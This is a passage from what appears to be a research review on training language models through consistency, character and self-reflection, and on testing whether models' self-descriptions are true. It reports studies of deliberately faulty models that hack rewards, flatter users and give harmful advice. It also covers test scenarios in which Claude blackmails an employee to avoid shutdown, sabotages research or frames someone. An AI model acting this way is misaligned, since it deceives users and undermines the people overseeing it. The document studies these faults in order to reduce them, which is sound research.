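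Llama models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 77.0% instead of 78.1% at judging mathematical solutions, and 90.9% instead of 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from paid annotators. An earlier method that relied on logical consistency alone scored only 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks. The newer method's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the model's existing concepts, and little from the ban on contradictions.

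The result on misconceptions shows that agreement doesn't always preserve popular errors. A model that repeats a myth when asked a question may still be able to tell myths from facts when labeling a thousand claims by a single standard. But the questions have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no access to Llama's training data.

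The method finds only concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they did not tell the model this. The model did no better than chance. They also found that the method's labels were more useful for teaching than correct labels with the same number of errors added at random. They suspect that the method's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the model's mistakes would also follow a pattern, and training could make them more regular.

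In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores answers, on labels from a base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. On average, this assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison shows that they meet the company's existing standard about equally well.

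The search uses no labels, but Qiu and colleagues, whose theory of coherence also covers this method, point out that the process as a whole still involves supervision because it relies on a base model that has already learned from data.

### The same answer with and without a hint

Another kind of consistency training targets influences that should not affect an answer. Suppose one user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and another asks the same question but adds that the answer is probably 14. The right answer is 7 in both cases. Bias-augmented consistency training trains the model to answer the question with the hint the way it answered the question without it, so the method doesn't require knowing the right answer.

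*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested nine such influences. Training against one of them also reduced the effect of the other eight, so the models had learned more than to ignore a particular phrase. But the method needs a neutral version of the question, which doesn't always exist. For example, if a model favours whichever option comes first, no version is neutral because every list of options has an order.

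The method also assumes that the neutral answer is better. If the café chatbot recommends the lease even when the user hasn't stated a preference, this training will teach it to recommend the lease to everyone.

### A test on deliberately faulty models

Africa and Mani, two researchers at AISI, investigated whether consistency training makes existing faults worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, worked with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. This let them measure the fault before and after each kind of consistency training. They induced four faults:

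- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The models learned from about 1,000 examples, and the tests checked whether they would, for instance, write a program that only works on the test cases or choose the most lenient grader.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Here the examples were risky financial advice, and the tests were 56 open questions on other matters, such as what a user should do if she has had enough of her husband.
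- Sycophancy was agreement with a user's wrong answer. The models saw about 20 examples in which a user correctly calculated a greatest common divisor and the assistant confirmed it. In the tests, the user's answer was wrong.
- A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive, and the tests reversed this pattern.

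After this training, the fault rate averaged 76.1% for reward hacking, 18.0% for emergent misalignment, 77.6% for sycophancy and 40.3% for the spurious correlation.

Africa and Mani then tried seven methods. Five of them have the faulty model write answers to new prompts and fine-tune it on the results:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
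- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different procedures for choosing words, and a separate ranking model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, one with a chain of thought and one in a data format. It keeps the plain answer if another model judges that it matches at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement runs the draft-and-revise loop once and keeps the revised answer.
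- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer.

The other two methods are bias-augmented consistency training and activation consistency training, which makes the model's internal activity on a prompt with a hint resemble its activity on the neutral prompt. "Consistency" is a loose label for this collection, since self-refinement, for example, never checks whether two answers match.

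In one example, Africa and Mani first taught Llama-3.1-8B to hack rewards. The model then answered 500 new prompts three times each, a program kept the answer in which the model was most confident for each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They carried out 602 such runs on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They compared this method with plain self-training, in which the model answers each prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token, and learns from every answer.

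The table shows the average change in each fault for the smaller models, in percentage points. A negative number means the fault became less common.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
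| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation consistency training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Because results varied so much between runs, Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often a fault became less common. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160. The spurious correlation fell in 86 of 173 runs, as expected from chance, and sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. This count doesn't distinguish a rise from no change, which could matter for models that already agreed with almost every wrong answer.

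The large reductions in the last two rows may have occurred because the models lost most of their abilities, including the ability to exploit a scoring rule. After these two methods, the models scored about 26% and 28% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. After the other five methods, they scored about 52%.

### Why selection is probably not the main cause

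Several of these methods produce a few candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when such a choice spreads a fault. Let Y be a random answer to a prompt, S(Y) its score, and Y\* the highest-scoring of k independent answers. Let M(Y) be 1 if an answer shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that an answer with the score s shows the fault is

η(s) = P(M(Y) = 1 | S(Y) = s)

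If η(s) never falls as s rises, then

P(M(Y\*) = 1) ≥ P(M(Y) = 1)

and the left side can only grow or stay the same as k increases. If η(s) never rises, the inequality is reversed. In other words, choosing the best-scoring answer spreads a fault if faulty answers tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers flatter the user but 40% of the low-scoring ones do. A random answer is flattering 60% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers has a high score unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so it is flattering 0.875 × 80% + 0.125 × 40% = 75% of the time. If 60% of the answers in each group were flattering, choosing the highest-scoring answer would not change the rate of flattery, however many candidates there were.

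The experiments mostly resembled this last case. For most combinations of method and fault, the rate of faulty answers varied by less than ten points between the lowest and the highest scores. Choosing among more candidates didn't strengthen the effect either. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, where reward hacking started at 22.8%, self-rewarding cut it by 22% with one candidate and not at all with eight. Selection can't have caused the reduction with one candidate, because there was nothing to choose between.

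Africa and Mani suggest that the training answers as a group differ from what the faulty model would normally write. They express this as the average over prompts of

D(Q ‖ P)

where P is the faulty model's distribution of answers, Q the distribution of the answers used for training, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Plain self-training supports this explanation, because it reduced reward hacking without any selection. The source of the answers also mattered more than their quality. When answers from the original small Llama model replaced half of the training answers, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. Answers from a much larger Llama model shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%.

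This evidence is stronger against selection than it is for the alternative. It is still unclear why training on its own unselected answers would rid a model of a fault, and Africa and Mani do not give a full causal explanation.

### What made the models more sycophantic

Sycophancy may have a different cause, because plain self-training didn't increase it on average, while self-refinement raised it by 7.8 points. Both methods start with the model's most probable answer, but in self-refinement the model is then prompted to improve that answer. A flattering model may make its answers more flattering when it revises them, and training may then reinforce the habit in the model's weights.

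The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Africa and Mani compared self-refinement with plain self-training on the same models and random seeds, and found no statistically significant difference in sycophancy. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from plain self-training, and its p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. The methods also differed in how randomly the models sampled words.

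The pattern was similar when an independently trained reward model chose the answers. Sycophancy fell in just two of 20 runs, although the average increase was only 1.5 points. A model's preference for its own writing therefore can't fully explain the pattern, and reward models may also favour agreeable answers.

Africa and Mani think that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of confirmation and praise, whereas the models hacked rewards in many different ways. To measure this, the researchers compared the training answers of a small and a large Llama model, and found that they diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But a difference between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one of them.

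Bias-augmented training made Africa and Mani's models more sycophantic, although the method had succeeded in earlier experiments. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also found that two newer variants, which match other parts of a model's internal activity, reduced sycophancy. Those experiments used ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions are usually sound, so training them to copy those answers removes the sycophancy. Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to neutral prompts were often sycophantic, and the training taught them to copy those answers.

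### How far the results reach

The researchers induced all four faults artificially, and sycophancy that comes from 20 examples about common divisors may differ from the kind a commercial chatbot picks up while learning to please users. A small model might also agree with a wrong divisor because it can't work out the right one. Other language models judged many of the answers, and their errors could affect the measured rates. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals, although they expect it to be a stable fault.

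The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Across the five methods that train on written answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by only 0.2 points in the version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Most chatbots have had such instruction training. The increase in the base version matters to developers who build their own assistant from a base model and apply consistency training early.

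The paper's general safety result is also hard to interpret. After consistency training, the average score on StrongREJECT, a test that uses harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The main text treats this rise as more compliance with such requests, but a passage in the appendix describes higher scores as safer.

Only 40 of the 602 runs used models with 70 billion weights, ten for each fault. Sycophancy rose by an average of 8.2 points in these runs, much as in the smaller models, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. But reward hacking, which had usually fallen in the smaller models, rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average. Larger models may carry out reward-hacking strategies more reliably, which would make the fault more stable. Ten runs are too few to settle this, but they support Africa and Mani's advice to test for faults again after consistency training, on a model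 of the size people will use.

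## Experiments that train a model on reflections about its character

In Africa and Mani's experiments, models learned from their own answers to ordinary questions. Developers can also train a model on text about the kind of assistant it is or should be. They usually begin with a constitution, a written statement of the values and character they want the model to have. Anthropic has published one for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec.

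A constitution doesn't affect a model's weights until developers turn it into training text. In Constitutional AI, that text consists of the model's revised answers. Developers can also put the constitution into the context while a model writes examples and remove it before training, so that the model learns to behave as if it were reading the constitution. They can also train the model on documents that discuss the constitution. The most literal kind of self-reflection is training a model on diaries and letters it has written about its own character.

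### From a list of traits to a diary

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues tried this in *Open Character Training* (2025) on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and flattering ones. Two characters are benevolent. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and "loving" is gentle and cares for all living beings. Another is malevolent and hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

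The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."

The model then learned to imitate a teacher. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered many prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers trained the small model to favour the teacher's answers over its own, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the teacher's answer, y⁻ the small model's answer, π₀ the small model before this training and π the same model during it. Training lowers

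−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. The square bracket measures how much more the training has raised the probability of the teacher's answer than that of the model's own answer. At the start it is 0, which gives a loss of about 0.69. When it reaches 20, the loss is about 0.13. Maiya and colleagues added two further terms, one to keep training stable and one that directly raises the probability of the teacher's answers.

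In the third step, the model wrote about itself, responding 1,000 times to each of ten prompts for a total of 10,000 reflections. One prompt was "Write a long diary entry honestly reflecting on your beliefs, values, and character", with a note that future versions of the model would recall the entry. Another was "Write a detailed letter to an old version of yourself", meaning a version from before the model's sense of self had fully developed. Other prompts were requests for a Wikipedia-style biography or the model's personal backstory.

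The model also had the constitution in its context while it wrote, so much of the content came from the researchers, who removed the constitution before training. In one biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant character said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, which restated the constitution. The letter prompt also asked how the model had developed during training. A model has no record of its training to consult, so it probably made up its answer.

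Finally, the model held 2,000 conversations of ten turns with itself, playing both sides in the same character. In half of them it could talk about anything, and in the other half it was invited to reflect. These conversations were much more varied than the diaries and letters, and Maiya and colleagues found that including them made model collapse less severe. They fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens, compared with about 6 million in the imitation step.

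### What the reflective stage added

Maiya and colleagues compared the finished models with copies that had only imitated the teacher, to see what this last stage contributed. In one test, the original model answered a user's question in its usual helpful tone. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. A model with a weak character might keep the tone of the first answer.

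A separate program guessed which of the 11 characters had written each reply. The researchers scored its guesses with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). For the sarcastic character, precision is the share of replies the program labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that it labelled sarcastic. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it equals 1 if the program makes no mistakes.

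In another test, GLM 4.5 Air read pairs of replies and chose the more coherent one. The table shows both results, averaged over the 11 characters.

| Model | F1 after imitation only | F1 after imitation and reflection | Comparisons won against imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

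The researchers also told models to stop role-playing, with instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." On average, models that had gone through the reflective stage stayed in character more reliably than models that had only imitated the teacher. Models that were only given the constitution in their context often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

These results concern stability across contexts. The judge seems to have used a looser standard of coherence, rewarding clear replies that fitted the prompt. Neither test measured whether a model's statements were consistent with each other, or whether its diary matched its behavior.

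Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits a model preferred to express. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and GLM 4.5 Air inferred the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving character. Character training therefore made the models more alike in how they behaved, not only in how they described themselves. However, this comparison measures the effect of the whole method, so the imitation step may have caused most of the change.

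### Why reflection may not be the cause

The finished models had more training than the models they were compared with, and all the additional text was in character. Another 8 million tokens of sarcastic answers to ordinary questions might have made a sarcastic model just as stable. Without such a control, the experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of extra training in character.

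In the "Tell me more" test, practice with longer conversations could explain much of the rise in F1, even if the diaries and letters contributed nothing. Each example in the imitation step consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the models had no practice at staying in character for a second turn. The self-conversations gave them ten turns of practice.

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so its judgments may have favored replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges could introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters. They also suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the reflective texts to find out why the texts help. The three models they trained all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models might need less of this training to keep a character.

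### Strengthening a bad character

The method also made the malevolent character more stable. Its constitution included a promise to give plausible advice that would mislead or harm people. After training, the Llama model preferred argumentative traits and avoided remorseful ones. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, the model asked leading questions about whether she had any real reason to stay. Maiya and colleagues found such replies more believable than the crudely villainous replies of some earlier misaligned models, one of which had suggested hiring a hitman. Users would find the subtler replies harder to recognise as malicious.

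Good characters didn't guarantee accurate answers either. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Qwen model's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving character. The standard errors were about one point, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Yet Maiya and colleagues describe the malevolent character as the only one with notable losses.

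Results varied by model. Llama lost three points with the flourishing character and almost nothing with the loving one, while Gemma gained slightly with both. Qwen improved by about ten points on another test, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to. Evidently, training a model on a character that promises to tell hard truths does not make it better at knowing what is true. Because these tests compared only the original and finished models, they don't show whether imitation or reflection lowered Qwen's score.

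### Answers that explain themselves

Reflection can also appear in training examples that aren't diaries, such as one in which the model declines a temptation and explains why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such explanations on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Their tests were fictional scenarios in which the model could gain something by behaving badly. In one, it handles a company's email, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and can blackmail him because it has also read about his affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

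Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across the three scenarios. The researchers had it respond to thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned it on them. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the context, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 examples, so the size of the sets doesn't explain the difference.

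The first set of examples contained some ethical reasoning. In one example, the model considers sabotaging a rival system and declines because this would compromise its integrity. The second set contained more ethical reasoning, and probably better reasoning, since the instruction also gave the model values to reason from. The fall from 15% to 3% therefore shows that the explanations in the examples matter, but it does not show that longer deliberation helps a model regardless of its content. The reasoning was part of the visible response because the researchers had switched off the model's separate chain of thought.

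The most efficient training data showed the model advising a user who faces an ethical problem. For example, if Ana wants to overstate the café's takings to get a loan, the model explains why she shouldn't and helps her make an honest case to the bank. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the model as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios in which the model itself faced the temptation. The advice also led to better results on a broader set of safety tests that didn't resemble the training examples.

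Claude Sonnet 4 first wrote the advice under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution. A new instance then read the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. As in Constitutional AI, people had supplied the standard for the revision. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, compared with about 1% for the full procedure.

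### Documents about the intended character

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that Claude had written about its constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added stories about AI systems that behave well, some of which describe how a character handles criticism or sets boundaries. None of this text was a model's report about itself. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large collection of these documents and stories.

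The researchers compared this format with self-description in a chat. For each document, Claude wrote a question that a user might ask about the assistant's values, and the answer was a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it, but the difference between the formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while chat answers may teach them that the assistant makes things up about itself.

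A model can learn a description without applying it to itself. Even after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI was given a name other than Claude.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on this kind of document between their initial training and their fine-tuning as assistants. They first showed how the documents affect what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained why the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of American culture. Both copies were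 then fine-tuned on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct. Their documents discussed a specification of how an AI should think about being replaced. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on these documents, then on simple conversations in which the assistant followed the specification. They again tested the models as an email agent that could protect itself by harming people or leaking data.

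The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its developer's written rules before answering. Li and colleagues imitated its fine-tuning stage by adding a chain of thought to the example conversations and leaving out the documents.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
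| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Written reasoning helped one model much more than the other, and reading the documents first gave better results in both models than written reasoning alone. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used more example conversations. With up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. Li and colleagues emphasise that models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations after reading the documents, but this count excludes the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves.

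The reasons in a specification also affected how models used it. Some models trained on five bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 2% when the specification explained the values behind each rule, and to 12% when it had many detailed subrules instead. The two longer specifications were the same length, so length does not explain the difference between them.

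### Reflections in the first and third person

All of these methods start with a model already trained on a huge collection of text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead put reflections into that collection. They selected about 10% of the documents and inserted a short comment on the preceding text at a random point in each. A classifier had labeled half of the selected text harmful and half harmless. A typical comment was 53 tokens long, was written in the first person and referred to articles of a constitution. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text.

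Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the comments. The model in training could not have written them, because at the start it couldn't write anything. The comments expressed how an assistant with certain values would respond to a web page and did not describe the model in training. A marker before each comment linked it to the assistant's later role in conversations.

The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained on the comments throughout initial training followed the constitution better than models trained without them. They also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas not used in training. Adding the comments only near the end of initial training didn't reduce risky choices, but it did make the models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. The researchers determined the models' choices from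 the probabilities they assigned to the options, because such small models often hedge when they write freely. It is therefore uncertain how the models would act in practice.

To test whether the early comments shaped the assistant, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The finished model still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average over five articles, while a model not trained on the comments never cited it.

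In a test on models with 1.7 billion weights, the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person. Models trained on these comments followed the constitution about as well as models trained without comments, although they resisted harmful requests slightly better. Training on plain summaries of the documents gave similar results. Models therefore seem to need first-person comments to take on the values.

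But the first-person comments had an advantage in this experiment, because the fine-tuning conversations also contained first-person reflections, written in a similar way by another copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Minder and colleagues found that the reduction in risky choices depended on this match between the comments and the fine-tuning examples. Third-person comments might work better if the fine-tuning examples were in the third person too. In the studies by Kutasov and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, documents written mostly in the third person reduced misconduct considerably. A match between the stages of training could therefore matter more than the choice of first or third person.

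### Training a model to recognise its own writing

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a firmer sense of identity protects a model against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that narrow training can cause. They induced this misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and two open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or unpopular tastes in art.

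This training disrupted how the models described themselves. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their true developer. They also became worse at recognising their own writing. The researchers showed each model two summaries of a news article, its own and one by Claude, and asked which it had written. After the harmful training, nearly all the models did about as well as guessing.

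Tagade and colleagues' main remedy was to train models on 2,000 such pairs with the correct answer. The model only learns to answer "1" or "2", so this isn't written reflection. They compared this training with training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general knowledge questions. They averaged four measures of misalignment, including false answers to TruthfulQA and willingness to frame a colleague.

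When unpopular tastes in art had made GPT-4.1 misaligned, all four kinds of training reversed most of the misalignment. The average fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Recognition training left the most errors on TruthfulQA, at 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others, and it was the least effective of the four in Qwen2.5-32B. Identity therefore had no special role in the repair, and even training on counting words partly reversed the misalignment in some cases.

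Recognition training helped more when it came before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, all four measures of misalignment were then lower than without it, while each of the other kinds of training made at least one measure worse. Across the three models, only recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse, although training on correct medical advice protected better in one case.

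The researchers also trained models on the same pairs with random answers, to confuse them about their identity. This made the two open models more misaligned, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the confused versions of GPT-4.1, so the researchers couldn't measure their misalignment. Tagade and colleagues conclude that a disturbed identity contributes to misalignment. But training on random answers might increase misalignment whatever the subject, which could be tested by using random answers to a question unrelated to identity.

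One result doesn't fit the idea that a firm identity protects a model. Qwen2.5-32B normally receives a short statement of its identity before each conversation. When Tagade and colleagues removed this statement during the harmful training, the model became less misaligned, and its misalignment rate fell by more than half when the training data was risky financial advice. They suggest that a clearly defined character also gives harmful training something to act on. Another possibility is that the model learned its bad behaviour in conversations without the statement and showed less of it when the statement was restored.

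Two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 did use written self-reports, which were answers to prompts from a study of models that claim to be conscious. In the first, mixing self-reports into the examples of unpopular tastes reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless conversations. It also worked better than adding a statement to the training context that the model is evil, a method meant to keep the model from learning the bad behaviour as its normal character. Self-reports made up at most a third of the examples. In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code. Its descriptions of itself stayed mostly intact, and the same remedies worked less well.

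In the second experiment, the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports written by a misaligned GPT-4.1. The trained model became slightly more misaligned than the one that wrote them. Training on self-reports from the original model had no such effect. Training on a model's writing about itself can therefore pass on a bad character as well as support a good one.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

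The next table shows who wrote the text in each experiment and whether it concerned the model in training.

| Experiment | Training text | Writer | Is it about the model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Diaries, letters and self-conversations | The model itself | Mostly |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Answers to users' ethical problems | The model itself | No |
| Kutasov and colleagues, documents | Texts about a constitution, and stories | Claude | Partly, from the outside |
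| Li and colleagues | Documents about a specification | A language model | Yes, from the outside |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments on web pages | Another model | No, but in the assistant's voice |
| Tagade and colleagues, self-reports | Answers to prompts about itself | The model itself | Yes |

Models' conduct improved greatly even when they had not written the training text themselves and when the text was not about them, so neither condition is necessary for a large improvement. Because the experiments also used different models, amounts of text and tests, they cannot show whether either condition helps.

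Whether a model writes its own training text could matter for several reasons. A model assigns high probability to its own phrasing, so training on it should change the weights less than training on unfamiliar text with the same content. Africa and Mani's faulty Llama model improved more when half of its training answers came from its own original version than when they came from a larger model. Maiya and colleagues chose self-written text partly because of earlier work in which models passed on traits to other models with the same initial training, even through text that seemed unrelated to those traits. None of these reasons depends on the model having self-knowledge. Authorship would matter for self-reflection in particular if the model's text contained true information about its own tendencies that another writer would have missed.

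A crossed experiment could decide whether authorship matters. Two different models would each read the same constitution and write reflections in response to the same prompts. Researchers would then train a copy of each model on its own reflections and another copy on an equal amount of the other model's. Let s(i, j) be the share of new dilemmas that model i handles well after training on text by model j. The effect of a match between writer and learner is

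[s(1, 1) − s(1, 2)] − [s(2, 1) − s(2, 2)]

Suppose model 1 simply writes better reflections than model 2. Model 1 might score 80% after training on its own text and 70% after training on model 2's, while model 2 scores 75% after model 1's text and 65% after its own. The effect is then 10 − 10 = 0, because both models learn more from model 1's text. If model 2 instead scored 65% after model 1's text and 75% after its own, the effect would be 10 − (−10) = 20 points, because each model would learn more from its own text.

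A positive effect could still come from familiar wording. To test this, a third model could paraphrase all the reflections without changing their claims. If the advantage disappeared, it had depended on the wording. If it remained, it probably came from the models' claims about themselves, and researchers could check whether those claims were true. They could also train another group of models on the same number of ordinary conversations in character, to see whether reflection has any benefit beyond that of practice.

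## Tests of whether a model's written self-descriptions are true

The café chatbot wrote in its review that it had advised Ana to sign the lease because she wanted to. If this is false, and it actually recommended signing because her message praised the location before giving the rent, the review can still improve the advice by making the chatbot compare the rent with the takings. But an engineer who believes the review might remove users' wishes from their messages, and the next user who praises the location first would still get the same bad advice.

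Better conduct therefore doesn't show that a model has explained itself correctly, and people need both. Good test results are a reason to trust a model in similar cases. In cases that nobody has tested or can watch, people depend more on the model's reports, such as its answer to whether it took a shortcut somewhere in ten thousand lines of code. Accurate reports aren't enough on their own, because a model can describe a harmful habit correctly and still have it.

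*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, which rules out a model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to. This dependence must be internal to the network, so a model that infers from its own earlier replies that a user has tricked it does not qualify, because anyone could infer the same from the transcript. Finally, the model must register the state before describing it. If researchers stimulate a network so that it says "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything beforehand.

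The requirement of an internal route is close to what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from her face or words. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on her while she slept, and correctly reports whether she has a fever. Her temperature caused her report, but she hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A report that fails this test may still be true.

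### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has privileged access to its tendencies, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied the same record of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with questions about short hypothetical answers. For example, a model had to give the second character of the response it would write if it were continuing the text "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models could not use a chain of thought, so they could not write "Fuji" first and read off the letter.

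Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, using 30,000 examples, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training set. Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained each model to predict another model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% with more examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain Llama's advantage in predicting itself.

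The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character of its answer. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training to predict another model cut the error only to 21.3 points.

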